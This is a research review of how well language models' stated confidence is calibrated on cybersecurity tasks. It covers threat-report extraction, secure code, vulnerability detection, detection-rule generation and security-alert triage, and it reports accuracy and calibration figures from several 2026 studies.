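In cybersecurity, it is much harder than in medicine to judge how far to trust a current model's confidence. There are only a handful of security studies, which mostly test a few models each and measure different things on different tasks, while medicine has calibration results for dozens of models, many of them on large sets of exam questions.

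*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) comes closest to repeating the work of Mezzi and colleagues. Qian gave the same collection of reports to two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and to OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol. This time the models stated their confidence in each finding from 0 to 100. The two cheap models were clearly overconfident, with average confidence from 80 to more than 90 and accuracy from 5% to 32%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.53 and 0.94, and GPT-6.1-Sol did no better.

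Part of this gap comes from strict scoring. The answer key listed only the main items in each attack, with at most two vulnerabilities per report, while GLM-5.3-Flash listed 15 on average. In a weighted sample of findings, only about 1% had no basis in the text. About 66% were real names or numbers from the report's background, and another 20% concerned the attack but weren't in the key. Counting that 20% as correct would have raised accuracy to about 30%, still far below the stated confidence. Two other language models did most of this sorting, and no human has checked it.

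The instructions also affected accuracy. When Qian limited DeepSeek to three items of each kind, the share of its listed vulnerabilities that were correct rose from 6% to 38%. The model can evidently leave out some of the background when the number of items is limited.

The stated confidence scores were of little use as a filter because more than 97% of them were 80 or higher. Qian got a better filter by running each report five more times and counting how often each finding reappeared. Reviewing the top 20% of vulnerabilities by this count would have caught 96% of the correct ones, but more than 80% of the vulnerabilities in that group were still wrong according to the answer key. For attacking groups, the method failed at the top of the list, where 11 of the first 13 findings were wrong.

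Running a model repeatedly can't expose a mistake it makes every time. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used several AI agents to look for software defects, documents three cases in which all the agents agreed on a wrong finding.

Qian also took 45 reports and added to each a single sentence that falsely blamed the attack on an unrelated organisation. DeepSeek accepted the false attribution 73% of the time and GLM 96%, with high confidence. This resembles the K3chang example, but the test is harsh because a model that extracts a report's claims should repeat this one. In a fairer version, the added sentence mentioned a fake vulnerability and explicitly described it as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still connected it to the attack in 27% of the reports, with an average stated confidence of 98, while GLM did so in fewer than 5%.

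### Confidence in code and detection rules

Programmers face a similar problem when a model rates the security of code it has just written. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested this with 36,000 short programs from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence was about 0.25 for Gemini, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also measured overconfidence directly, and it was nearly as large as the ECE.

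Token probability was much worse calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.80. In Bentegeac's medical study, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, but that study used the probability of a single letter. The probability of a whole program mostly reflects how ordinary the code looks, and insecure code can look ordinary.

Siddiq and colleagues asked the models to assume that the code worked, but counted every program that failed its functional tests as insecure. This makes the models look worse calibrated than they were. Among programs that worked, the expected calibration error fell by about a third, to between 0.15 and 0.29.

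The danger at high confidence, on the other hand, is greater than the paper suggests. It states that GPT-4o-mini's code was insecure about 33% of the time when confidence was above 0.8, but it defines that figure as the share of all the model's programs that were both confidently rated and insecure. At most 15% of the programs were secure, so at least two-thirds of the confidently rated ones were insecure.

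*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that calibration varies widely even within the single task of detecting vulnerabilities in existing code. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' certainty ratings ranged from under 0.02 to 0.49, depending on the model and the measure. Some ratings with a high ECE still ranked the findings fairly well.

The way a question is worded can make a model's confidence more useful. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe a system at Amazon that writes detection rules for newly published vulnerabilities. When the model rated its confidence in a rule as it wrote it, the score was always between 0.7 and 0.9 and didn't separate good rules from bad. The team then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet two narrower questions. What is the chance that the rule misses some of the attacks described? And what is the chance that it looks for something that merely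 tends to accompany the vulnerability? They combined the answers:

confidence = (1 − chance of missing attacks) × (1 − chance of looking for the wrong thing)

A rule with a 20% chance of the first fault and a 10% chance of the second gets a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On 100 rules, this score had an AUC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17. Asking about faults worked better than asking whether a rule was correct.

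In a trial on 50 vulnerabilities, the new check left 67% fewer rules that flagged harmless traffic, without losing any good ones. The score was not the only reason for this improvement, because the system also used Claude's written criticism to improve rejected rules. Security engineers at Amazon still review every rule before the company uses it.

### Alerts that models dismissed

Large organisations also have teams who sort through alerts from their security software, most of which are harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of having a language model do this. The model could search the organisation's records before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst. Of 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to a multi-stage attack scenario in a research dataset, and every approach missed at least 40% of those.

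The study showed where unjustified certainty came from, though it didn't measure calibration. When a search found nothing, the models tended to treat this as a sign that the alert was harmless. In such cases, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Defenders who trusted a broken React2Shell test also mistook a negative result for a sign of safety.

Asking the model to check its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but turned 132 wrong. In many cases the model only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

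Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent commits to a decision, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges between them or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to an analyst. With the same underlying model, it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The team designed it after studying failures on these same alerts, so it may do less well on new ones.
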